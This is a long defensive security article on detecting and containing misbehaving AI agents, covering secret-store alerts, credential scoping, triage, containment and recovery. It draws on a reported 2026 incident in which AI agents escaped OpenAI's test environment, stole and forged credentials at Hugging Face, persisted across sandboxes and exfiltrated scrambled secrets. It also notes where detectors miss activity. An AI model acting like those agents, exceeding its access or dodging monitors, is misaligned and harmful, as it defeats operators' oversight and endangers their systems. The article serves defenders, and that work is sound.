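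AWS explains that each GuardDuty finding compares activity with behavior during a "profiling period", and it groups that behavior into frequent (daily or weekly), infrequent (a few times a month) and rare (less than once a month). Distinguishing infrequent from rare behavior takes at least a month of data, which suggests that GuardDuty uses at least that much history. It is therefore prudent to assume that the detector is weak during a new agent's first month.

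Microsoft comes closer to alerting on the pair, but it pairs the principal with a whole vault. Its alerts fire when a user, an application or a combination of the two accesses a vault it doesn't normally access. If a service always reads three of a vault's 50 secrets, reading the other 47 creates no new combination of service and vault. The practical remedy is to keep the most sensitive secrets in their own vaults, so that a service that doesn't normally read them would have to access an unfamiliar vault.

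Microsoft also looks for an unusually high number of operations in a vault, and for a principal that lists the secrets and then reads them when it doesn't normally do so. Microsoft associates the second pattern with "secret dumping", and it fits OpenAI's description of what its agents did. Another alert fires when a principal changes a vault's access policy and then reads a secret, which could mean it has just given itself permission.

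Google Cloud's list of detectors for AI agents includes none for reads from Google's secret store. It does include preview detectors for commands that search an agent's container (its isolated software environment) for private keys or passwords. The process that watches the container can take up to a minute to start, so these detectors may miss an agent that searches in its first few seconds. Other detectors report when an agent fetches a token from the metadata server, which supplies a cloud machine with its own credentials, or generates tokens for a different account.

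Other security companies offer closer matches. Vectra AI's *Azure Suspicious Key Vault Extraction* describes a detector that triggers when an account accesses items in a vault it has not accessed before, or when an identity reads a type of credential that is unusual for it. Elastic's *Azure Key Vault Excessive Secret or Key Retrieved* detects many reads in a short time. Its companion rule, *Azure Key Vault Unusual Secret Key Usage*, includes guidance for investigators to check the vault's name, the operation and the source address, and to look for locations unusual for the user.

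An operator can also build the new-pair alarm from the store's log and a list of known pairs. The list should go back more than a year, because if it covered only 30 days, a job that reads a password once a quarter would set off the alarm every time. In the company with 200 services, a full list would have only 800 rows, so there is no need to shorten it to save storage.

Because the learning periods are unknown, the best way to find out what a built-in detector catches is to test it. The operator can have a harmless test service read the same three secrets for a month and then read a fourth. If no alert arrives, the operator needs a custom rule.

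### Shared accounts, rotations and copies

Several services often share one account. If ten services with three secrets each use the same account, the log shows 30 known pairs for it. An attacker who hijacks one service can then read the other 27 secrets without creating a new pair. OpenAI may have had the same problem, since continuous integration systems often need the secrets of many projects. OpenAI doesn't say which secrets the stolen identity normally read, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 956 would have formed new pairs.

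Rotation, the planned replacement of old secrets with new ones, can look like a mass theft because a rotation program may go through every secret in a store overnight. Vectra AI lists backup and compliance scripts among the harmless causes of its alarm, and a backup that copies the whole store will read the decoys too. The operator can exempt these programs, but only when they run under their own identities, at the scheduled times and from their usual machines. If an exemption were permanent, a thief who stole the exempt identity could read secrets at any time without setting off the alarm.

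Rotation can also set off the new-pair alarm if the rule identifies secrets by version, because each replaced secret then counts as new. Rotating every secret in the 200-service company would cause 800 false alarms. Matching on the secret's name avoids this.

Programs often cache a secret, which means they read it once and keep a copy in memory. If the service in the worked example did this and started once a day, its 40 reads would fall to three, and the store would have no record of how it used the copies. A thief who takes a copy from the program doesn't need to contact the store. Agents have also stolen credentials without any read that a secret store could log. At Hugging Face, they got their first production credentials from a worker's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. At OpenAI, they found the pipeline tokens on a disk.

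Many credentials were never in a secret store. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, and login details for another service in an archive of a public text-sharing site. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* that OpenAI's models also searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for other people's leaked keys and used them.

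An agent running on a developer's laptop may also find plenty of credentials without requesting any from a secret store. McDaniel writes that thieves took more than ten valid, unencrypted credentials from over 44% of developer laptops. McDaniel presents this as evidence about the average developer, but the figure covers only laptops already infected with data-stealing software, which may not be typical.

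Honeytokens can cover some of these places. A fake key in a configuration file raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with it, but not when an agent reads the file. Google's detectors for commands that search for keys can fire earlier, when the search runs, but a legitimate coding agent may run similar commands when a developer asks it to remove passwords from a project.

### Do short-lived, narrow credentials matter more?

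McDaniel argues that limiting what an agent can reach before it starts matters more than detecting misuse while it runs. An agent that uses a valid key can look normal until it does something dangerous, and by then the key has already given it access. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells credential security and profits if customers accept this argument. McDaniel still calls runtime detection necessary and recommends combining the two.

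A narrow credential gives access to only a few things, and a short-lived one expires soon, often within an hour. AWS recommends both. The events of July 2026 support narrow credentials more strongly than short-lived ones.

If the identity that read the 956 secrets had been allowed to read only 20, the agents could have taken at most 20 with it, about 98% fewer. That limit would have worked even if nobody had noticed the agents. Detection had a fair chance that day because the alert came well before the reads, but the agents still got the secrets. Limited permissions also stopped an attempt to read the cluster's secrets at Hugging Face, where the stolen machine credentials let the agent see only that machine and the software container it was using. Other agents later got in with more powerful credentials.

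A short credential lifetime would probably have made less difference to the 956 reads. At one read per second, an agent could read them all in 16 minutes, well within an hour. Expiry also does little against an attacker who still controls the machine, because the machine keeps receiving fresh credentials. The script that agents installed on Hugging Face's workers, for example, collected temporary credentials every time a worker started.

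Forgery is an even bigger problem. On July 13, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens and used it to make an administrator token. Six days later, agents in a separate test found the signing key in leftover files and made another. OpenAI notes that these agents didn't need to keep a hidden foothold, because they could make a new administrator token at any time. Even if each token had lasted only five minutes, the agents could have kept making more until OpenAI replaced the key.

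Short token lifetimes help most with old leaks. If the 14 Hugging Face tokens had expired an hour after someone accidentally published them, they would almost certainly have been useless by the time an agent found them, and the agents would have needed another way in. By contrast, the tokens that Artifactory issued to agents on July 9 were valid for a year.

Narrow credentials help with both prevention and detection because, like the removal of unused tool permissions, they make refusals more informative. If a continuous integration system needs hundreds of secrets, the operator can give each project's pipeline its own identity. An attacker who steals one pipeline's token can then read only that project's secrets, and the first attempt to read another project's secrets sets off an alarm.

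## Hugging Face, July 2026: from anomaly alert to incident response

The July intrusion also set off alarms at Hugging Face, where the agents were outsiders using stolen credentials. The company's detection system found the attack, but the agents still spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Most of what went wrong happened between the alarm and the start of incident response, which involves confirming an attack, stopping it and repairing the damage.

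### What the alarm found and when people acted

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security records. The company discovered the intrusion when this system connected several such signals. The disclosure doesn't give the number of signals, the time of the first alert or the false alarm rate. It is evidence that this kind of triage can find an attack by agents, but not that it does so reliably.

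Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a much longer timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Three outside accounts of it agree that the alert got too low a priority. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post for the network security company Cato, Waizel (2026) writes that the AI-based tools combined ambiguous signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but didn't rate it critical enough or alert the on-call staff quickly enough. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) agrees and adds that the mistake delayed the response. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) instead blames missing correlation, meaning that no person or system connected the signals during the attack.

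Waizel and ZenML are probably right, because Hugging Face credits correlation with finding the intrusion. The company's fix also fits their explanation. A high-severity signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the old alert had waited, perhaps because of the weekend.

July 11 was a Saturday. In the table below, the first time comes from OpenAI and the others from noze.

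| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first data extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 04:38 | Agents extract data from a Hugging Face server | – |
| Saturday 19:53 | Agents create a privileged container that gives them full control of a machine | 15 h 15 min |
| Saturday 21:23 | Agents connect a captured machine to the company's private network | 16 h 45 min |
| Saturday 22:43 | Agents get administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) | 18 h 5 min |
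| Monday 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cut network access | 57 h 36 min |

None of the three outside accounts gives the hour at which a person first responded. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection and response to "earlier this week". People therefore seem to have first responded on Monday, or on Sunday at the earliest. By then the agents already had administrator access.

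A faster response could have made a large difference, because the agents needed more than 15 hours to get from the first stolen data to full control of a machine. If the alert came early on Saturday and someone had cut the network by the afternoon, the agents would probably not have reached the other clusters. If it came only late that evening, even paging someone immediately would not have kept the agents out of those clusters, but it could still have protected the source code that agents copied on Monday.

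### What a daily count would have shown

Hugging Face recovered a log of the agents' actions, and noze gives the number for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Compared with the day before | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Nothing to compare | Escape from OpenAI's test environment, setup of a control channel |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Down 70% | Quiet reconnaissance |
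| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | 6.8 times as many | Spread through machines and networks |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Down 49% | Use of stolen credentials, access to source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Down 71% | Data theft, persistence, cleanup |

The counts add up to 17,613, the total on the replay page that accompanies Hugging Face's timeline.

An alarm set to fire when a day's action count exceeds three times the previous day's would fire only for Saturday, because Thursday has no earlier count to compare with and Friday's count is lower than Thursday's. If the software compares complete days, the alarm fires at midnight at the end of Saturday, more than an hour after the agents got administrator access. If it checks a running total, the alarm fires at Saturday's 3,406th action. That would be at about 10:40 a.m. if the actions were spread evenly, roughly six hours after the first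 data extraction.

The same alarm would not have fired on Sunday or Monday, because both days had fewer actions than the day before. Monday had the lowest count, even though the agents copied private source code that day. Averaging Thursday and Friday would not have given a much better baseline, because Saturday's count was 3.1 times that average, just enough to trigger the alarm.

Hugging Face couldn't have run this alarm at the time, because the counts come from the attacking agent's logs. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the actions from those logs, which were on a code sandbox. The agents had broken into the sandbox, which belonged to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and used it as a base. The counts include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

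Many of the actions took place outside Hugging Face. The 4,914 actions on Thursday and Friday, 28% of the total, came before the first data extraction, and on Thursday the agents were mostly escaping from OpenAI's environment and setting up their base. A count limited to Hugging Face's internal systems might therefore have risen from almost nothing on Friday to thousands on Saturday, a much sharper rise than 6.8-fold.

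To see that change, however, the company would have had to separate the agents' actions from everyone else's. A total of 7,677 actions in a day is only about five a minute, which a busy platform's ordinary traffic could easily hide. Alarms on single events look more promising, because a new privileged container or an unfamiliar machine on the private network is rare enough to check each time. Elastic (2026) lists ready-made rules for new privileged containers and for requests that read many secrets in quick succession. Elastic matched these rules to the attack afterwards, using public descriptions, so the list doesn't show how many would have fired.

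### Detection and triage when the suspect is an agent

The US standards agency NIST published its current guide to incident response, SP 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025. The guide organizes the work around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three prepare an organization for incidents, and the last three deal with them. A team takes an alarm through detection, triage, containment and recovery, all of which change when an agent is involved. The team uses what it learns along the way to improve its preparations.

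Detection is harder because an operator's own agent has a valid identity and permissions. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing legitimate permissions, and that monitoring has to account for attacks that succeed through persistence. An agent can keep trying harmless-looking routes until one works. Each failed attempt may be too minor to trigger an alarm, so the detection system has to connect the attempts, as Hugging Face's did.

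Triage means deciding whether an alarm is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. When an employee's account behaves oddly, the person on duty can call the employee and ask. An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because planted instructions may shape its answer too. The audit log helps more. For an operator's own agent, the person on duty should find out:

- what the user asked for, and whether the flagged action serves that request
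- what outside text the agent read shortly before its behavior changed
- which credentials it can use, and which other agents share them
- whether it or any copy of it is still running

Hugging Face couldn't look up the request or the prompts because the agents weren't its own. Its responders had to infer from the intruder's behavior that it was an agent. According to Elastic's summary, they noticed that it repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled attacks with malformed commands and searched for terms from a benchmark. Elastic recommends using such signs as context, not as grounds for blocking. That is sensible, since a harmless agent that has lost track of its task may also repeat itself or send malformed commands.

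The amount of evidence is another difficulty. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. At one minute per action, one person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read 17,613 actions. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials, and reports that this took hours instead of the usual days.

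Hugging Face first had to change models because the commercial ones it tried refused to analyze the attack commands. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. Waizel also mentions programs that give approved security teams access to commercial models with fewer refusals, although Cato takes part in such programs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

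During triage, responders should also establish what the intruder did not take, preferably from a log the intruder couldn't alter. noze reports that the agents read an internal database at Hugging Face, but that network traffic records ruled out a bulk copy. The agents' own log would have been weaker evidence because it might have been incomplete.

### Which alarms should page someone

An alert that arrives at 04:38 on a Saturday goes unanswered for more than 52 hours if nobody looks at it until 09:00 on Monday. Whether that delay matters depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. A search agent that makes five times its usual number of calls may only waste money, while a payment agent that makes a few extra calls may be sending money to a thief. The severity of an alarm should therefore depend on the possible harm as well as the size of the anomaly.

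| Signal | Page someone | Open a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call rate | A session exceeds three times its baseline and the agent can pay, delete or send data outside the company | The same rise in an agent that can only search public material, or slow drift over several weeks |
| Denied access | Five or more distinct tools blocked in an hour, or one attempt that the agent's job could never require, such as creating a user | Many denials on one tool, or a surge that matches a recorded policy change |
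| Secret reads | Any read of a decoy, more than ten distinct secrets in ten minutes, or a first read of an especially powerful secret | Any other new pair of principal and secret |
| Model cost | Spending exceeds a burn-rate threshold in both windows, or the provider reports heavy use that no known agent accounts for | A gradual rise that stays below the burn-rate thresholds |

These assignments are judgments, and an operator should adjust them to each agent's permissions. The secret-read alarms deserve the fastest response because they can be set up to rarely fire by mistake, and a stolen secret may give access to many other systems. The tool-call alarm is the most likely to wake someone unnecessarily, especially at an operator with thousands of sessions a day.

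The table treats each signal separately, which could repeat Hugging Face's mistake of leaving a serious pattern at low priority. A further rule can raise the severity automatically:

page if one principal sets off two different ticket-level alarms within an hour

Suppose a company has 100 agents, and each of the four signals produces one false ticket per agent every ten days. That makes 40 false tickets a day. If they occur independently, two different signals will produce false tickets for the same agent within an hour of each other about once every two days across the company. In practice, the rule would fire more often because tickets are correlated. For example, a new task can raise an agent's costs and cause denials at the same time. The rule would still page the person on duty far less than 40 times a day.

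Each page also needs a named recipient, and if that person doesn't respond within, say, ten minutes, the software should page someone else. Otherwise an alarm with the right severity can go unanswered for hours because one phone was on silent.

### Amazon's order for containment

Containment comprises the steps that stop an agent from doing further harm. AWS recommends three steps, in this order:

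1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Block the agent's credentials by attaching a policy that denies every action to its role, the identity it uses for Amazon's services. Keep the role itself for the investigation.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

The copy comes first because the evidence can disappear when the agent stops. The agent's working memory may contain the planted instruction that misled it, and its pending operations show what it was about to do. AWS also values the copy because it means investigators don't have to rely on the agent's own logs.

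Blocking the role is better than deleting it because investigators can still see which permissions the agent had and match the role to log entries. Amazon checks a role's permissions at every request, so the block also affects temporary credentials the agent has already received.

The notice can prevent a second incident, because programs that depend on the refund agent can fail or retry endlessly if it suddenly stops responding. A fallback might send each refund request to an employee until the agent is running again.

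The agent keeps working while its memory is being copied. If the copy takes two minutes and the agent is reading one secret per second, it will read 120 more. An operator can avoid most of this by first freezing the agent's container or virtual machine, which stops the program but keeps its memory intact. If freezing isn't possible, the software can put a time limit on the copy and block the credentials when the time runs out, because losing the copy does less harm than letting the agent steal another hundred secrets.

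### Why stopping the process is not enough

AWS lists stopping only the agent's process as a common mistake, because the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions. Many companies run agents under software that restarts them after a crash, so a stopped agent may be back within seconds.

Hugging Face faced an extreme version of this problem. The agents worked from short-lived sandboxes. According to ZenML, each new sandbox started with a fresh identity and a random machine name, and the agent then downloaded its tools again, restored its control channel and continued the attack. noze reports that the agents also set up self-restarting programs across eleven machines. Ending any one process would therefore have achieved little.

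Blocking one role also doesn't stop agents that can make their own valid identity tokens. The agents at Hugging Face could do this because they had stolen a signing key, and only replacing that key stops it, as with the forged tokens at OpenAI. Amazon's block doesn't cover passwords and tokens for other companies' services either. If the refund agent has a payment provider's key in memory, the operator has to cancel that key with the provider.

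Since the agents ran outside its systems, Hugging Face couldn't save their memory or block their original identities. According to ZenML, the team instead found that the attackers were entering through the software that reads datasets' configuration files, so it shut that software down and cut internal network access. It then replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected clusters. The outside provider also had to help shut down the sandbox the agents used as a base. An operator should therefore keep emergency contacts for every provider whose services its agents can reach.

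### When containment should be automatic

AWS recommends automatic containment above a set severity and warns that an agent can continue for hours while a manual process waits for someone to act. The events of the weekend at Hugging Face support this. Waizel similarly calls for "preapproved, focused containment actions", which the security team can use during an attack without asking for permission.

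The objection is that most alarms may be false. The alarm described earlier produces about 100 false alarms a day. If each one shut down a company's only support agent for 30 minutes, the shutdowns would total 50 hours a day, and the agent would hardly ever run.

A simple calculation shows how precise an alarm must be before automatic containment pays. Let p be the alarm's precision, H the harm that containment prevents when the alarm is true, and C the cost of containment when it is false. Containment is worthwhile on average if:

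p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

The amounts below are invented for a refund agent:

| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is true | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% |
| Block the payment tool | $500 | $15,000 | 3.2% |
| Block the whole agent | $5,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Block an account shared by ten services | $50,000 | $20,000 | 71% |

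At 1% precision, only ending the session is worthwhile. At 50%, the first three actions are all worthwhile, and blocking the whole agent has a slightly higher average net benefit than blocking the payment tool ($7,500 per alarm against $7,250). In the last row, stopping one bad agent also stops nine healthy services, which is another reason to avoid shared accounts.

An operator rarely knows H well, and a single disaster can matter more than the average, but the calculation is still useful for comparing actions. It favors starting with a narrow action and paging a person to decide on the rest. The narrow action also gives that person time to investigate. If the payment tool is already blocked, for example, taking another 20 minutes is much less risky.

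Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. Someone who knows that a company's support agent is shut down after trying five forbidden tools could plant instructions that make it do so. The attacker would steal nothing but could keep the service offline. Ending only the affected session makes this much less effective. The operator should also be able to override the automation, and AWS recommends a manual procedure for quarantining and restoring agents. One of AWS's two suggested designs lets staff and software use the same prewritten steps, so an employee under pressure doesn't have to improvise.

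### Recovery and lessons

Recovery begins with listing what to replace, and agents can make that hard. The agents at Hugging Face compressed and scrambled stolen secrets before sending them out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that the team recovered after working out the scrambling key. Replacing only the credentials from the simple search could have left the other three-quarters usable.

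ZenML reports that Hugging Face went beyond the list of stolen secrets and replaced credentials even for clusters that the agents hadn't directly accessed. According to ZenML, the company also rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch. It gave each cluster separate credentials and blocked workloads from the metadata service, which had supplied the agents with cloud credentials. Replacing credentials this broadly takes more work, but it is safer when the list may be incomplete.

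Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes in its source code, according to noze. OpenAI describes an agent that modified a private repository, opened a draft request to change the code and made the automated tests contact an outside address. That request was closed and its branch deleted without any change reaching the product. The two accounts can both be true if the review covered only what still existed. A review after an agent's intrusion should include deleted branches and completed test runs, because agents can quickly create and remove many temporary things.

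If an operator's own agent saved a planted instruction in its long-term memory, it will read the instruction again after the operator restores the software. The operator should restore the memory from before the incident, remove the text that contained the instruction, and narrow any permissions the agent misused. The operator should also exclude the incident's data from the alarms' baselines. AWS recommends requiring more than one person's approval before an agent returns to service, to prevent someone from reactivating it too early.

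AWS also recommends testing containment every quarter, including isolating the agent, switching dependent workflows to their fallbacks and capturing evidence. A company with Hugging Face's problem could pass this test, because the test starts after someone or something has decided to act. A better drill is to run a harmless version of the attack on a Saturday night, without telling anyone on duty, and measure how long it takes for a person to respond and for the agent to lose access.

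A team can use dwell time and alert coverage to track whether its response improves. Dwell time is how long an intruder has access before the defenders remove it. At Hugging Face it was about 58 hours, counted from the first data extraction to the last recorded action. Alert coverage is the share of alerts that someone investigates, so a team that investigates 30 of 40 alerts has 75% coverage.

If a language model's review counts as an investigation, a company can reach 100% coverage while a correctly identified attack waits for a person. A team can also raise its coverage by raising its alert thresholds, which leaves fewer alerts to investigate but may lengthen dwell time. Dwell time is also an incomplete measure, because a team can calculate it only for the intrusions it finds.

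Waizel suggests tracking the time between detecting a connected set of signals and enforcing a protective measure. Of the metrics, this one comes closest to capturing what failed at Hugging Face. In a lab test by Cato, an agent took 40 minutes to get administrator control of a company network. Cato sells network security and built the lab for this test, so 40 minutes is not a forecast for real companies. But if a team had needed an hour to go from a connected alert to a blocked credential, that agent would already have had administrator control.
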